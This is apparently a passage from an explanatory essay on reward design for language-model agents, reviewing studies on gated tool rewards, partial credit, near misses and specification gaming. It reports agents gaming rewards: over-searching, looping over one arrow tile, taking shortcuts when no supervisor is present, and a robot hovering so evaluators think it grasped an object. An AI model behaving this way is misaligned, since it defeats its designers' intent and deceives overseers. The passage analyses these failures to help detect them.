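where *E* is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, *T* is the credit for choosing suitable tools, and λ is 0.5. The sign term is a gate, so good tool use earns nothing if the verdict is wrong.

When Hu and colleagues removed the gate, the model searched too much in both training and testing. They call this reward hacking and think it probably happened because the model could still earn substantial credit for tool use when its verdict was wrong. GRPO could make this worse, because if every verdict in a group is wrong, the gated rewards are all equal, while the ungated ones still favour the attempts with the most tool credit.

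The gated tool credit was useful, since without any tool credit the model avoided searching and its accuracy dropped. Doubling the weight of the gated credit made no statistically significant difference, so the condition on the credit mattered more than its size. Even without the gate, the highest reward still required a correct verdict. The excess searching resembles the earlier result with the recall-only tool reward, which also omitted the requirement to avoid unnecessary calls.

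In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a single competition problem with the answer 117. A judge gave partial credit for five steps of the solution, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. They gave the later steps more credit because they worried that equal credit would let the model stop at a "good enough" partial solution.

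Clay and colleagues also subtracted 0.3 if the model went round in circles without reaching the answer. They justify the penalty by saying that models often repeat early steps to collect partial credit, but they don't measure this. Their formula counts each step only once, so repetition would raise the reward only if it led the judge to credit another step. Repetition would be a more serious problem if the reward credited every repeat.

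The reward also gave 0.6 for the answer 118, which comes from counting one solution twice. The model's success rate still rose from 3.9% to 92.2%, compared with 10.2% under a sparse reward, so the model did not get stuck on this near miss.

By contrast, a copy that the researchers had first trained to avoid the correct answer never gave it, though its average reward climbed to about 0.6. A model would average 0.6 by always answering 118, or by completing all five steps and then giving another wrong answer. Clay and colleagues see the rise as evidence that the model was relearning the intermediate steps, and they may be right.

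### How language-model agents game a simple reward

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on text versions of small grid games. Each game has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wants. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track. It earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but it can also earn this reward without completing laps by stepping back and forth over one arrow.

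GPT-5-mini fell into this loop without training on the game, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. The prompts didn't state the objective, which accounts for part of the problem. Adding an instruction to complete laps raised another model's hidden reward, that of Qwen3-235B-Instruct, from −9.1 to 22.0, still far below the 48.4 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned without the instruction.

Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train four sizes of Qwen2.5 on the observed reward. In Boat Race, the 7B and 14B models ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Neither had such a gap before training. In another game, where the agent could take a shortcut without punishment when a supervisor was absent, the 14B model reached about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden one.

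The researchers attribute these results to a failure of exploration, in which the models find a rewarding loop immediately and never try a full lap. But trying one might not have helped much, because the observed reward for laps is barely higher than for the loop. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned an observed reward of 24.1 for its laps, about two points more than the trained models got for the loop. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that the reward omitted most of what mattered.

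Several standard remedies failed in the games where the researchers tried them: credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves and a bonus for varied output. These results show that gaming can persist as models grow from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They are weaker evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026, which are far more capable and work on much richer tasks. The 14B runs on these two games also stopped before training had fully converged.

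### Is a near miss a mild form of gaming?

Near misses can reasonably be treated as a milder problem than specification gaming, because the reward still ranks a full match highest and the record of checks shows which requirement failed. A designer may be able to fix the problem with a gate, a better starting model or more exploration, without learning anything new about what users want. The outcome may also be partly useful, like the itinerary that repeats one restaurant, whereas a robot that has only flipped a brick has made little progress on its task.

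There is also a strong case that near misses and specification gaming share a cause. In both, the agent earns reward for something other than the finished task, and both fit Skalse and colleagues' definition. They can also arise in similar ways during training. Çağatan and Zhao's models settled on an easy source of reward before they found the intended behaviour, much as policy gradient can settle on a likely near miss.

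Rewarding an intermediate step can even change which policy earns the most reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a goal has a large reward, *M*, but reaching it sends the agent to an ordinary state for a very long time. If the proxy also rewards an intermediate state, the agent can stay there and earn *M*/20 per step on average. Staying is then the best policy under the proxy, although the designer wanted the agent to pass through. A WebShop agent can't keep collecting partial credit this way because its first purchase ends the episode.

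The failures therefore overlap in how they arise, but better optimisation affects them differently. If full matches are attainable without much risk, an agent that optimises its reward better should produce fewer near misses. If a requirement is omitted or the checker is weak, better optimisation can make the outcome worse. Krakovna warns that a stronger learning algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss, so accurate specifications become more important as algorithms improve.

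However, some near misses are more than mild failures, such as a payment to the wrong person. Near misses differ from gaming in how the reward treats the failure, not in how much the failure harms the user.

### Telling the failures apart in practice

Suppose three agents each handle 100 requests like the one for the wide shoe, and each always makes the same kind of mistake. Human reviewers then compare the purchases with what the shoppers originally asked for:

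| Agent's mistake | Score | Success rate | Purchases reviewers accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the wrong size | 75 | 0% | 0% |
| Buys a narrow shoe | 100 | 100% | 0% |
| Buys a shoe described as "not waterproof" | 100 | 100% | 0% |

A high score with a low success rate suggests near misses, but a checker that doesn't recognize synonyms can produce the same pattern. Reviewers can tell the difference by inspecting the failed requirements.

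When the score and the success rate are both high, neither shows whether the list omits a requirement or the agent has exploited the checker. Finding these failures then depends on what the reviewers are given. Reviewers who see only the list of four requirements can catch the shoe that isn't waterproof but will accept the narrow one. To catch both, they need the shopper's original request. If the shopper never mentioned a requirement, its omission may go unnoticed until the shopper returns the shoes.

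Training curves can also help distinguish the two. When an agent is stuck on near misses, its success rate stays low while its score levels off below 100, as with the model that reached an average reward of 0.6 without a correct answer. When an agent games the specification, its measured success rate can keep rising while reviewers accept fewer of its outcomes.

Agents can also fool human evaluators. Krakovna describes an agent that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the evaluator thought it had succeeded. A second camera angle would probably have exposed this, but more ratings of the same video would not.
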